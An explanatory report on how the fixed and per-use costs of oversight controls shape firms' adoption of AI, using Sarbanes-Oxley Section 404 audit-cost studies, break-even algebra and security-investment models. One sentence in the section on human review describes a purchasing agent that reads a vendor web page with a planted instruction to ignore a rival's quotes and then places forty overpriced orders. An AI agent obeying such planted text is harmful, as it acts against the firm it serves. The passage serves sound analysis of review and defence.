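# How the Cost of Oversight Controls Shapes Firms' Choice Between Safer and Riskier AI

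## Oversight costs in AI and the audit law used to study them

An oversight control is any check that makes an AI system's errors or misuse less likely or easier to catch. A firm can test a system before relying on it, monitor it in use, have a person review its outputs, or limit who may operate it. Each control takes money or time, and a firm can often avoid much of the expense by choosing a system with fewer checks. The best-measured precedent for that choice comes from accounting. Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires public companies to assess their own accounting controls every year, and many of the larger ones must also pay an outside auditor to test those controls.

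### A hiring tool with checks and one without

A hypothetical company of sixty people expects 400 applications for twelve jobs this year and wants software to rank them. One vendor's tool comes with test results on whether it ranks equally qualified men and women differently, logs every score, and holds each rejection until a recruiter has reviewed it. Another vendor's tool also produces a ranked list, at a third of the price, but has no test results, log or hold. Reviewing the first tool's rejections would also take the recruiter about 32 hours, at five minutes each.

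The tool with the tests, the log and the hold is "controlled AI", and the cheap one is "less controlled AI". The labels are relative to these controls, since the cheap tool may well have a password and some testing.

Assurance is evidence, often from an independent party, that controls exist and work. A report from an outside tester who had access to the tool is assurance, but a line about bias testing in the vendor's brochure is only a claim. If the recruiter reads every rejected application but nobody keeps a record, the company has a control without assurance. The company could also pay for an assurance review and learn that a control it relied on does nothing.

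The vendor is the provider, the firm that develops the AI model or system, and the hiring company is the deployer, the firm that uses it in its own business. Here the provider pays for the bias tests and recovers the money through the price it charges, while the deployer pays the recruiter.

The bias test is a fixed cost, the same however many applications the tool processes, while recruiter review is a per-use cost that rises with each application. If the sixty-person company had to commission its own outside test for $20,000, it would pay $50 for each of its 400 applicants. A retailer with 400,000 applicants would pay five cents each for the same test, though its recruiters would still need five minutes per rejection. Somewhere between those two levels of use there may be a break-even scale, above which controls save a firm more than they cost.

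If the small company decides that the controls cost too much, it has options besides buying the cheap tool. It could pay for the controls anyway because it fears a lawsuit or a bad hire. It could also reclassify the use. For example, if a rule covers software that decides who gets an interview, the company can keep the software, call it an inbox sorter, and have the recruiter sign off on whatever order it produces. Or it could read the applications by hand, which is not automatically safer for applicants, since a tired recruiter also has biases and leaves no log.

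Some of these responses are easier to observe than others. A firm that pays has an invoice, and one that gives up on AI may show up in a survey of adoption. Reclassification leaves almost no evidence, because on paper the regulated use never existed, so a regulator who counts only the compliant firms will overestimate how well the rule is working. Accounting is a good place to study this problem partly because US companies must declare in public filings whether the audit rule applies to them.

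### What Section 404 requires

*Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, begins its history of the law with the financial-reporting failures that came to light from 2001 on, most prominently at the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. Restatements and bankruptcies followed, harming thousands of shareholders and employees. Congress passed the act in July 2002 to make company accounts more reliable.

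The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 already required public companies to keep accounting controls, as the Center for Audit Quality (2019) notes. Section 404 mostly added assurance about those controls. Its text in the U.S. Code, *Management assessment of internal controls*, requires each annual report to state that management is responsible for the company's controls over financial reporting, and to give management's own assessment of whether they were effective at the end of the year (subsection (a)). Under subsection (b), the accounting firm that audits the company's accounts must attest to, and report on, that assessment. The auditor must do this attestation as part of the ordinary audit, with no separate engagement.

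The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit regulator of auditors that the same act created, sets the rules for the work. Under *AS 2201*, its standard for these audits, the auditor works from the top down. They begin with the financial statements and ask where a serious error could arise, then look at company-wide controls, such as the board's supervision of reporting, and then at particular accounts. For the accounts that matter most, they usually do a walkthrough, following a single transaction from its origin to the company's books with the same documents and software that the staff use. For a sale, that might run from the customer's order through the credit check and the invoice to the ledger. Along the way, the auditor asks the people involved what the procedures require of them.

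The auditor then tests individual controls. Suppose a company requires a second employee to approve every large payment. The auditor tests the rule's design by asking whether it would prevent or catch a significant error if competent people with the right authority followed it. The auditor also tests its operation by checking whether people actually follow the rule and know what they are doing when they approve payments. The PCAOB ranks the evidence for operation from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting the documents, and performing the control again to see if the result is the same. Asking alone is never enough. Riskier controls need more evidence, and the auditor should vary the tests from year to year so that the company cannot predict them.

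The auditor looks for material weaknesses, which are flaws in controls, or combinations of flaws, that leave a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the accounts will go uncaught. Management cannot call its controls effective if there is even one. A material weakness can exist without any error having happened. If the second signature on payments is missing all year, the auditor may find a material weakness even though every payment was correct, because the auditor assesses what errors the controls could have let through.

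Research on Section 404 also relies heavily on restatements, which are a company's corrections of accounts it has already published. The PCAOB treats a restatement for a material error as an indicator of a material weakness, and when GAO looked at 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023, management had cited ineffective controls in 93 of them. That finding cannot be generalized to all companies. A restatement also only happens once somebody notices the error, so a company with poor controls and nobody checking could go years without one. Cunningham, an academic at the University of Delaware, told a House panel that a company with strong controls can still misreport and one with weak controls can report accurately, according to Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*. Restatements and material weaknesses are therefore imperfect signs of each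 other.

### Who is exempt

Every public company must do the management assessment, but only companies above the size threshold must also have an auditor's attestation, a requirement that has applied to them since 2004. For smaller companies, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, repeatedly postponed the requirement until Congress permanently exempted them in 2010.

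The dividing line depends mainly on public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors. Companies above $75 million are called "accelerated filers" because they must file their reports sooner, and those at $700 million or more are "large accelerated filers". The table follows GAO's description of the rules as of June 2025.

| Company | Public float | Annual revenue | Management assessment, 404(a) | Auditor attestation, 404(b) |
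|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Under $75 million | Any | Yes | Exempt since 2010 |
| Low revenue | $75 million to under $700 million | Under $100 million | Yes | Exempt since 2020 |
| Newly public ("emerging growth company") | No separate float test | Under $1.235 billion | Yes | Exempt since 2012, for up to five years |
| Accelerated filer | $75 million to under $700 million | At least $100 million | Yes | Required |
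| Large accelerated filer | At least $700 million | Any | Yes | Required |

Each exemption had a different purpose. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 spared the smallest companies a cost that many thought was out of proportion to their size. The JOBS Act of 2012 was meant to draw more young companies onto the stock market, and Georgiev (2026) describes its exemption as temporary. A newly public company loses it after five years, or sooner if its revenue exceeds the limit, it issues more than $1 billion of certain debt over three years, or it becomes a large accelerated filer. The SEC's 2020 rule change helped companies such as biotechnology firms that investors value highly years before they have anything to sell.

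It is easier for a company to become an accelerated filer than to stop being one. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) explains that companies measure their float on a single day, the last business day of their second fiscal quarter. A company whose float reaches $75 million on that day can become an accelerated filer, but its float must then fall below $60 million for it to lose that status on float alone. A high share price on that one day can therefore bring on an audit cost that a modest fall in the price will not remove.

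An auditor still checks an exempt company's accounts, but examines its controls only to plan that work. If the auditor finds a material weakness, they report it in writing to management and the board's audit committee. Investors get no auditor's opinion on the controls. According to the SEC, companies below accelerated status, which are exempt, made up 51.9 percent of companies filing reports in 2024 but only 1.2 percent of total public float. In May 2026, the SEC proposed extending the exemption to most of the remaining companies.

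### How far the comparison with AI goes

Several features make Section 404 unusually good for studying how firms respond to expensive controls. GAO found that companies' audit fees rose by a median of $219,000 in the year they lost their exemption. Much of the expense is fixed, as with the bias test on the hiring tool. When the SEC widened the exemption in 2020, it said that these costs do not scale down for small companies.

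The law also lets researchers study what outside verification adds, because all public companies must assess their controls but only some must pay an outside auditor to verify them. The audit duty starts at a sharp threshold, so a company with a float of $74 million and one with $76 million are probably much alike in other respects. Comparing them gets closer to cause and effect than comparing small companies with large ones. If an unusual number of companies sit just below the threshold, a pattern called bunching, some of them are probably staying there on purpose.

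The filings also span two decades, covering the start of the rule and three rounds of exemptions, each of which changed the rule for some companies but not others. GAO could draw on filer status and audit fees for 8,085 companies in the SEC's public database. Because the attestation has to be part of the ordinary audit, auditors rarely bill for it separately, and researchers have to infer its price from changes in total fees. Even so, outsiders can learn far more from these records than they can about our sixty-person company, which has no reason to disclose which hiring tool it bought or why.

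The comparison has other weaknesses, and the most basic concerns what the duty attaches to. Section 404 applies to an "issuer", a company whose securities put it under the SEC's reporting rules. To escape the attestation, that company has to stay private, leave the stock market, or keep its float down. Changing its accounting software would not remove the duty. A deployer of AI can quickly switch tools, or move one task to an unmonitored system and leave the rest where they are. Avoidance is therefore likely to be easier in AI than the accounting record suggests. If the duty attaches to each product, a firm with ten AI systems may also face ten sets of checks.

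However, an AI provider can test a tool once and spread the expense over all its customers. Public companies mostly can't share costs this way because each company's accounting controls are largely its own. The closest equivalent in accounting is packaged software. When a company with simple systems relies on it, the PCAOB lets the auditor focus on the controls built into the package and the company's general controls over its computers.

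The people at risk also differ. Section 404 exists for investors, who can respond when assurance is missing. Several studies that GAO reviewed found signs that newly public companies with lighter disclosure duties pay more for capital, because buyers of their shares know less about them. Those duties cover more than the attestation, so the studies cannot isolate the attestation's effect, but companies clearly bear part of the cost of weak assurance. Some exempt companies buy an attestation voluntarily. A job applicant whom the cheap ranking tool wrongly rejects usually doesn't know it happened and cannot respond by selling shares. A deployer therefore has less reason to pay for controls voluntarily than a company seeking investors does.

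A size threshold suits audit law better than AI oversight. Public float is a sensible measure of how much outside investors could lose, which is why exempting half of all companies leaves out so little of the market's value. A company's size is less closely tied to the harm its AI tool could do. A staffing agency with sixty employees might score more applicants in a year than a manufacturer with six thousand.

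Last, people know much more about accounting controls than about AI controls. Auditors have had a standard for testing accounting controls since 2004. Companies have a common framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body that writes guidance on internal control. The current version dates from 2013, and COSO extended it to generative AI, which produces text, images or code, only in February 2026. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) keeps the framework's five components and 17 principles and applies them to eight types of AI use. This suggests that much of the accounting approach carries over, at least as a way of organizing the work.

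Audit testing methods carry over less well to generative AI. The accounting firm EisnerAmper (2026) notes in its summary of the guidance that generative AI's outputs are probabilistic and need validation before anyone relies on them. The auditor's strongest test is to perform the control again. A second employee who re-adds a column of figures should get the same answer, but a generative model that ranks the same 400 applicants twice may order them differently, so the tester needs to decide how much change is acceptable to interpret the result. PCAOB also generally expects automated controls to be less risky than ones that depend on a person, provided the company maintains its computer systems properly. That expectation suits software that does the same thing every time, and an auditor who applied it to a generative model would probably test too little.

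## When a firm gains by paying for controls

A firm that isn't required to use controls will usually pay for them only if they save it more than they cost. Because part of that cost is fixed, whether they do depends heavily on how many tasks the firm gives the AI system. Simple algebra is enough to compare using controlled AI, using less controlled AI and not using AI.

### The break-even scale

As an illustration, suppose an appliance retailer uses AI to answer customers' questions about installation and repairs. One reply in a hundred contains a mistake that a trained employee would not have made, such as a wrong part number. Each mistake costs the retailer $10 on average in replacement parts and repeat visits, so the average loss is $0.10 per reply. Even after this loss, the retailer gains $0.10 per reply compared with having its staff answer.

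The retailer could add a package of controls. Yearly testing, logging software and someone to run them cost $200,000 whatever the volume, and an automated second check costs $0.02 per reply. Together they catch 70 percent of the mistakes, which saves the retailer $0.07 per reply.

Call the fixed cost F, the per-use cost v, the loss that controls save the firm on each task d, and the number of tasks in a year N. Controls pay for themselves when

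(d − v) × N > F

so the break-even scale is F/(d − v). For the retailer, that is $200,000 divided by $0.05, or 4 million replies a year. If d is no larger than v, the controls never pay, because each extra task adds at least as much to the bill as it saves.

The recruiter's review of rejections in the hiring example may be such a case. If the recruiter costs $40 an hour, each review costs about $3.33, and the reviews lose money at any volume unless they save the company more than that per rejection.

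Only losses that the firm itself bears count toward d. If a wrong part number wastes the customer's afternoon and the retailer never hears about it, preventing that mistake adds nothing to d.

### Three ranges of use

If a rule requires the controls, the firm must choose between controlled AI and no AI. That choice also depends on the firm's gain per task from less controlled AI, g, which is $0.10 here. Less controlled AI earns the retailer g × N. Controlled AI earns (g + d − v) × N − F, or $0.15 per reply minus $200,000. The retailer therefore does better with controlled AI than with no AI only above F/(g + d − v), or about 1.33 million replies a year.

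| Replies a year | Gain from less controlled AI | Gain from controlled AI | Best choice with no rule | Best choice under a fully enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100,000 | −$50,000 | Less controlled AI | No AI |
| 2 million | $200,000 | $100,000 | Less controlled AI | Controlled AI |
| 4 million | $400,000 | $400,000 | Either | Controlled AI |
| 8 million | $800,000 | $1,000,000 | Controlled AI | Controlled AI |

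Above 4 million replies, the retailer pays for controls even without a rule requiring them. Between about 1.33 million and 4 million, it pays only if a rule requires it. Below 1.33 million, a fully enforced rule makes it give up AI and have staff answer instead.

Under the rule, a firm with 100,000 replies a year loses $10,000 by giving up AI. The loss rises with volume to about $133,000 at the threshold of 1.33 million replies, then falls to zero at 4 million. Below the threshold, smaller firms lose fewer dollars, but every firm loses its entire gain from AI.

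Few rules are fully enforced, so a firm will weigh the expected cost of a penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. At 1 million replies, less controlled AI is worth $100,000 to the retailer. A $500,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of detection has an expected cost of $50,000, so the retailer keeps using the AI. If the chance rises to one in four, the expected cost is $125,000 and the retailer stops using AI. No fine makes it buy the controls, because at this scale AI with controls leaves it $50,000 worse off than no AI. At 3 million replies, any expected penalty above $50,000 makes controls the best choice.

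A low enough fixed cost, F, would lead the retailer with 1 million replies to pay for controls, which a larger fine would not do. If F fell below $150,000, the retailer would comply with an enforced rule and keep its AI. Below $50,000, it would pay for controls even without a rule.

### When outsiders bear part of the harm

Suppose the retailer stops paying for repeat visits, so that each mistake costs it $5 and its customers $5. The controls still prevent $0.07 of harm per reply, but the retailer bears only $0.035 of that. Its break-even scale rises from 4 million replies to about 13.3 million. If it bore only a quarter of the harm, d would be $0.0175, less than v, and the controls would not save the retailer money at any scale.

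At 8 million replies, the controls would cost $360,000 and prevent $560,000 of harm, for a net gain to society of $200,000. The retailer would save only $280,000, a loss of $80,000, so it declines. Society still breaks even on the controls at 4 million replies, but the retailer doesn't until 13.3 million. The scale below which the retailer would rather give up AI than pay for controls falls only slightly, to about 1.2 million replies, because customers now also bear half the cost of the mistakes that the controls miss.

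Harm to outsiders also affects whether giving up AI is a bad result. Suppose each mistake costs the retailer $5 and its customers $30, perhaps because the wrong part damages the appliance. Then 1 million replies from less controlled AI would earn the retailer $150,000 and cost its customers $300,000. At that scale, the controls are too expensive to make the project worthwhile, and a rule that ends it would leave society better off.

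It is hard to measure how much of the harm from AI falls on the firms responsible, but *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence. The study matched 1,901 AI incidents to the securities filings of the companies that provided or deployed the systems. US companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so if a company never mentions a type of harm, it probably does not expect to pay much for it. The companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable information. In one such case, a change to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. A company may also omit a risk because it overlooked it, and the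 study did not estimate dollar losses, so its results cannot be used to calculate d. They do suggest that d is closer to the full harm when a product malfunctions than when damage is spread thinly over many people.

Lawsuits could close part of the gap by making the firm pay for harm. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows that they do so imperfectly, because the people harmed may never sue and the firm may not have enough money to pay them in full. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists both problems among four considerations in choosing between liability and safety rules, along with administrative costs and whether regulators or firms know more about the risk. The last consideration can favor liability, since a regulator who doesn't know a firm's F and d may require controls that cost more than the harm they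 prevent.

Outsiders can also gain from controls in ways unrelated to the firm's own mistakes. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI and labor, each firm that checks its AI systems also produces tools and lessons that other firms can use. Because the firm gets only a small share of that benefit, it checks too little. In the paper's more general version of the break-even result, a firm's best spending on checks rises with its liability and its use of AI, and falls to the minimum if nobody makes it pay for failures. Computer security has a similar problem, since one company's weak defenses can let attackers into another's network. For this reason, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers concluded in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that companies may rationally invest less in security than would be best for society.

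### The Gordon-Loeb model

The retailer has so far had to buy the whole package of controls or none of it, but a real firm also decides how much to spend. The standard treatment of that decision comes from two accounting professors, Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They consider a firm with some information to protect, such as a customer list. L is the loss from a breach, already multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. An attack succeeds with probability q if the firm spends nothing more on security, and with probability S(z) if it spends z dollars. Each extra dollar lowers S by less than the one before. The firm's net gain is

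[q − S(z)] × L − z

and it should stop spending when the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

In one of their versions, S(z) equals q/(1 + z/100,000), so the first $100,000 halves the chance of a breach. If L is $400,000 and q is 50 percent, the expected loss is $200,000. The firm does best by spending about $41,400, which lowers the chance of a breach to about 35 percent and leaves the firm $17,200 better off. Spending $100,000 would lower the chance to 25 percent but leave the firm no better off than spending nothing. If q were 25 percent or less, the firm should spend nothing, because even the first dollar would save no more than a dollar, as in the retailer's case when d is no larger than v.

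Gordon and Loeb also describe information that is too exposed to be worth protecting. When a company is trying to sell one of its divisions, so many people may know about the sale that monitoring employees would hardly reduce the chance of a leak. In their second family of functions, the firm in the $400,000 example should spend nothing when q is below about 10 percent or above about 70 percent. So a high error rate does not by itself make controls worthwhile. If reviewers can't spot an AI system's mistakes, d is small even when those mistakes are frequent and costly.

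Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that a firm's best level of security spending never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss. They proved this for two families of functions relating spending to the chance of a breach, and left open whether it held more widely. Later researchers found functions that justify spending up to the whole expected loss.

The ceiling also assumes that the firm already has some security in place, so adding more brings no new fixed cost. They note in a footnote that the firm would invest nothing if the fixed cost were large enough. In the $400,000 example, the firm gains $17,200 before fixed costs, so any fixed cost above that would be enough. If the firm had ten times as much to lose and the same S(z), it would gain about $1.2 million before fixed costs, about 70 times as much. Adding a fixed cost to the model therefore brings back the break-even scale,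 now measured by the size of the potential loss instead of the number of tasks.

The 37 percent figure is therefore a poor budget rule for AI controls. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies it to AI agents, systems that take actions such as placing orders, and advises organizations not to spend more than a third of the expected harm. At 6 million replies, our retailer's mistakes would cost it $600,000 a year without controls. The controls cost $320,000, more than half of that, but prevent $420,000 in losses. A retailer that followed the one-third rule would go without controls until it reached 15 million replies, nearly four times the number at which the controls begin to save more than they cost.

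Their own model of human review is more useful because it allows for errors that spread. If each mistake causes harm separately, the firm should review every action when the expected harm from an unreviewed one exceeds the cost of a review, and otherwise review none. But one error can lead to many others. For example, a purchasing agent might read a vendor's web page that contains a planted instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable, and place forty overpriced orders before the monthly review. At the book's illustrative rate of spread, the firm should review about a fifth of actions even when the expected harm from an unreviewed one is only 30 percent of the cost of reviewing it, and more than nine-tenths when it is 80 percent. So a firm may gain from reviewing some actions even when it would lose money by reviewing all of them. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody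 has measured these quantities for agents in actual use.

How much AI a firm uses may also depend on its controls. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, extends Gordon and Loeb's work to a firm that chooses both its security spending and how widely to use AI. When potential losses are small, the firm spends nothing on defenses specific to AI. Past a threshold, it spends in proportion to its use of AI, and when losses are severe enough, it stops using AI. At intermediate losses, better AI can lead a firm with weak controls to use less of it, if the firm can get more out of a better system only by giving it wider access to data and more authority to act. With fixed costs, which Choi leaves out, such a firm could get stuck, because weak controls would limit its use of AI and it would then use too little to justify the expense of better controls.

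### Savings that nobody can see

The retailer will have invoices for F and v, but it has to estimate d, the difference between the losses it had and the losses it would have had without the controls. Gordon (2007) told a House subcommittee in *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector* that the better a company's security is, the fewer losses it observes. Companies also rarely have data on the largest potential losses, which are lost customers and legal liability. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review backed by governments, lists among its evidence gaps how far firms can reduce risks in real-world conditions and how robust safeguards are for small and medium-sized enterprises.

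Uncertainty about d gives a firm a reason to wait, although it doesn't change the break-even scale, since a firm that cares only about averages would put its average estimate of d into the formula. Suppose the retailer handles 5 million replies and thinks d is equally likely to be $0.12 or $0.02. The average is $0.07, so the controls gain it $50,000 a year on average. If the vendor insists on a two-year contract, signing now is worth $100,000. If the retailer instead waits a year and finds out which figure is right, it has an even chance of gaining $300,000 in the second year and otherwise doesn't buy. Waiting is therefore worth $150,000, so the retailer waits even though signing now would also gain it money on average. Gordon describes this "wait-and-see" approach as consistent with how companies evaluate other investments.

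However, waiting helps only if the firm learns something in the meantime. Without logs, the retailer hears only about the mistakes that customers complain about, and a year later it may know no more about d than before. Darapaneni and colleagues similarly argue that an organization that cannot reconstruct what its agents did cannot know what its controls are worth. It may therefore make sense to pay for logging first and use what it shows to decide on the other controls.

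A manager who wants to buy controls must also compete for money with projects that promise revenue. Gordon told the subcommittee that most executives would rather raise revenue than cut costs, because the stock market rewards growth. If the retailer's finance director doesn't trust the $0.07 estimate and halves it, the break-even scale rises to 13.3 million replies, as it did when customers bore half the harm.

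### Why firms might pay more than this

Companies also worry about their reputation, their customers, and disasters that have never happened to them. These are good reasons to expect more spending on controls than the retailer's arithmetic implies, and the formula can include each of them.

Reputation raises d, but only for mistakes that the public can trace to the firm. If such a mistake becomes news, it can cost the firm far more than replacing a part. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, studied 54 cases in which US companies disclosed a serious cyber incident to investors. From the day before the filing to five trading days after it, their shares fell by 3.07 percent on average. Shares of companies worth less than $2 billion fell by 7.49 percent, while those of larger companies rose by 0.43 percent. For a company worth $500 million, a 7.49 percent fall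 is a loss of about $37 million. A small company may therefore have more to gain from controls than its volume of tasks suggests. But Block did not adjust for movements in the wider market, and the sample contains only incidents serious enough to require a filing. Gordon cited a study by Campbell and colleagues in which many breaches had no statistically significant economic effect.

Customers who leave after a bad experience add to d, and those who pay a little more for checked work offset part of v. A business customer that insists on assurance before signing a contract in effect pays part of F. If such a contract brings the retailer $120,000 a year in profit, the controls need to save only another $80,000, and the break-even scale falls to 1.6 million replies. The exempt companies that voluntarily buy an auditor's attestation may be responding to similar pressure from investors. Buyers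 can reward controls only if they can tell which firms have them, and if they can't, cheap unchecked work can drive out checked work.

The risk of rare, large losses also raises d. Suppose the controls would remove a 1-in-200 yearly chance of a $20 million lawsuit, perhaps over a repair instruction that starts a fire. That is worth $100,000 a year on average. At 2 million replies, it adds $0.05 to d, bringing it to $0.12, and the retailer breaks even at that scale instead of at 4 million. If the owners are risk-averse, meaning they would pay more than the average loss to avoid the gamble, the break-even scale is lower still. Gordon and Loeb assume a firm that is indifferent to risk and therefore exclude catastrophic losses, but they note that the best level of spending rises with risk aversion. Choi also expects risk-averse firms to be more cautious about using AI.

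This fear should be weakest in firms with little to lose. A company with $2 million in assets cannot lose $20 million, so removing the same 1-in-200 chance saves it only $10,000 a year on average. The people harmed would bear the other $18 million, which the company has no financial reason to count.

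## What Section 404 cost companies, by size and over time

Unlike the appliance retailer, a public company mostly can't read the cost of its Section 404 controls off its invoices, so researchers have to estimate it. Their estimates range from about $73,000 a year to more than $1 million. Much of that range comes from what they count. Some include only the auditor's extra fee, while others add the company's own staff and software. A company's first year under the rule also costs more than a routine one.

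### Why neither cost appears in the accounts

A company's internal costs are its own spending to set up, document and test its controls. GAO lists staff, consultants, software and travel between offices. These costs are hard to separate from other spending because the same resources are also used for other work. An accounting system that records who approved each payment supports the yearly control assessment, but the company would need most of that system anyway. If a salaried finance manager spends two weeks finding documents for the auditor, few companies would record that time as a cost of Section 404.

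The other cost is the auditor's fee for testing the controls and reporting on them. Companies disclose only the total audit fee, and even the audit firm might struggle to separate the hours spent on controls from the rest, because a walkthrough tests the accounts and the controls at once.

A 2013 study by Alexander and four colleagues, which GAO cites, surveyed companies about their Section 404 costs for roughly the 2007 and 2008 financial years. The 1,454 respondents reported average costs of $676,000 for the auditor's Section 404 work, $434,000 for internal labor, $208,000 for outside consultants and $83,000 for everything else. The total was about $1.4 million, and just under half went to the auditor. Some companies did not answer, and those that did had to guess how to divide their costs, as outsiders do.

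### When companies lost their exemption

Researchers can also measure how a company's total audit fee changes when the attestation requirement starts to apply to it. For its 2025 report, GAO identified 539 companies that lost their exemption for the first time in 2020, 2021 or 2022 and had not been buying attestations voluntarily. It drew 102 at random, 34 from each year, and found audit fees for 98. GAO warns against generalizing from such a small sample to all public companies.

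In the year a company lost its exemption, its audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies pay their auditor to look at the controls early. The year after, they rose by another $47,000. But a company that outgrows its exemption would probably pay more for its audit anyway, so the rule may not have caused all of these increases.

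To allow for growth, GAO fitted a statistical model to the 96 companies that had revenue, with data for 2019 through 2023. In simplified form, the model is

log(fee) = β × log(revenue) + Ω × status + year effect + company effect

Status is 0 while a company is exempt and 1 afterward. The year effect accounts for anything that raised all companies' fees in a given year, such as inflation, and the company effect accounts for lasting differences between companies, such as an unusually complicated business. Ω measures the effect of losing the exemption, which GAO estimates at 19 percent. Since all 96 companies changed status, the model largely compares each company's fees after the change with its own earlier fees.

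For a company that pays $1.5 million for its audit, 19 percent is $285,000. The model cannot show whether the cost is fixed because it assumes the same percentage for every company, which comes to $95,000 on a $500,000 audit and $950,000 on a $5 million one. It also omits internal costs. A biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fees from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs, some of them one-time. Those figures are a forecast, and the company, which had commented on the SEC's plans to widen the exemption, had an obvious interest in the answer.

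In its 2026 proposal, the SEC reviewed GAO's result alongside earlier estimates.

| Estimated cost | Companies studied | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| $73,165 a year | Companies worth less than $300 million | Audit fees |
| About $100,000 a year | Companies with revenue under $1 billion that began to comply | Audit fees |
| $210,000 a year | Companies that the SEC planned to exempt in 2020 | Total cost of attestation |
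| $219,000 | GAO's 98 companies | Rise in total audit fees in the first year |
| $759,000 | Public companies generally, by their own account | Audit fees, consultants and staff in the first year |
| About $800,000 | Four to seven biotechnology companies | Audit fees, consultants and staff |

The $759,000 figure includes one-time start-up work, so the SEC treats it as an upper limit on the yearly cost. The law firm Cooley's summary of the rule change, *SEC Amends 'Accelerated Filer' Definition to Exempt Low-Revenue Smaller Reporting Companies* (2020), reports that the SEC considered a saving of $210,000 a year "meaningful" for many of the companies it exempted. The table leaves out estimates that infer the cost from bunching, such as those in Dharmapala's *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Sarbox Section 404(B)* (2016).

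Most of these figures describe companies that were starting to comply. A company that gains an exemption after ten years of attestations may save less, because it has already paid to document its controls and train its staff. The SEC acknowledges that this may be true of its proposal to exempt about 1,596 more companies. Those companies are also larger than most that researchers have studied, so their savings might be higher in dollars but smaller relative to their size.

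### Companies on either side of the $75 million line

A simple comparison of fees before and after the law exaggerates what Section 404 cost. Companies that had to comply paid $5.1 billion in audit and related fees before the rule applied to them and $8.5 billion in their second year under it, according to the business magazine CFO. But Ettredge, Sherwood and Sun also found substantial increases at exempt companies, according to the University of Kansas's *Sarbanes-Oxley increased audit costs even for firms not under the regulation*.

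One possible reason is that auditors became more careful with every client after Enron. Schwartz and Evans also note in *Was It Market Power or Sarbanes-Oxley* that the act limited the other work auditors could do for the companies they audited, which may have left companies with fewer auditors to choose from and given those auditors more power over prices.

Exempt companies could also have paid more because of Section 404 itself, if the new work left auditors short of staff. The SEC cites a 2020 study by Dong, Tate and Xu that fits this explanation. It found that as larger companies faced new rules on controls and shorter filing deadlines, exempt companies waited longer for their audits if their auditor had many of those larger clients. To the extent Section 404 raised exempt companies' costs, comparing covered companies with exempt ones understates the rule's total cost.

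*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared US companies just above the $75 million threshold with those just below it, which could delay compliance. This comparison is still the best available way to isolate the rule's effect on the companies it covered. The forensic accounting firm Sequence Inc. reports that an earlier version of the paper found that audit fees effectively doubled.

Iliev also found that covered companies reported more conservative earnings, as the law intended. A company might, for example, set aside more money for customers who are unlikely to pay, which lowers that year's reported profit. On balance, though, complying reduced the market value of small companies. Share prices reflect both the expected benefits of better controls and their expected cost, so investors apparently thought small companies would lose more than they gained. Investors could have been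 wrong, since nobody had much experience with the rule.

In Iliev's comparison, small US companies could delay all of Section 404, including management's assessment. Iliev also studied foreign companies with floats under $700 million, which could delay only the auditor's attestation.

Four accounting professors later applied a similar method to companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million, using data from 2004 to 2015. Some newly public companies above the line are exempt from the attestation, and some companies below it buy one voluntarily, so the professors used the line to predict which companies would have one and scaled the difference in costs accordingly. For example, if average audit fees were $30,000 higher just above the line, and the share of companies with an attestation were 60 percentage points higher there, the attestation would add about $50,000 to a company's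 audit fees.

Audit fees were estimated to be about 50 percent higher at companies that had to comply. Internal costs were measured using selling, general and administrative expenses, the overhead category in which companies record most spending on accounting controls. Those expenses were about 25 percent higher.

The overhead estimate is hard to take at face value. For a company with $10 million in overhead, 25 percent would be $2.5 million, nearly twice the average total Section 404 cost reported in the 2013 study. Overhead includes salespeople, rent and advertising, so a modest difference between the two groups in any of these could outweigh the cost of controls. The audit-fee estimate is more convincing because fees measure the auditor's work directly.

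A roughly fixed cost could explain much of the gap between a 50 percent rise in audit fees and GAO's 19 percent. If a $219,000 increase was 13 percent of the earlier fee, a typical company in GAO's sample was already paying about $1.7 million. The same increase would be nearly half of a $450,000 fee.

In 2007, companies below the size threshold also had to start assessing their own controls, but the difference in costs between the two groups did not shrink right away. This suggests that most of the difference came from the auditor's attestation, although it may also have persisted because some small companies spent very little on their first assessments.

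### Why small companies pay proportionally more

Part of the work is the same whatever the company's size. An auditor has to trace a sale through the system whether the company makes a thousand sales a year or a million. In either case, the auditor may examine a few dozen large payments to test whether a second employee approved them.

Research that GAO reviewed found that larger companies could build more sophisticated control systems, which reduced their auditors' testing, while small companies' auditors might have to test more. A small company may also have to change how it operates. For example, if three people handle its finances, it might need a fourth so that nobody both enters and approves the same payment.

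*Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* (Gates and Leuschner, 2007), a summary of RAND Corporation research, includes a table of GAO figures on median audit fees as a percentage of revenue in the rule's first year.

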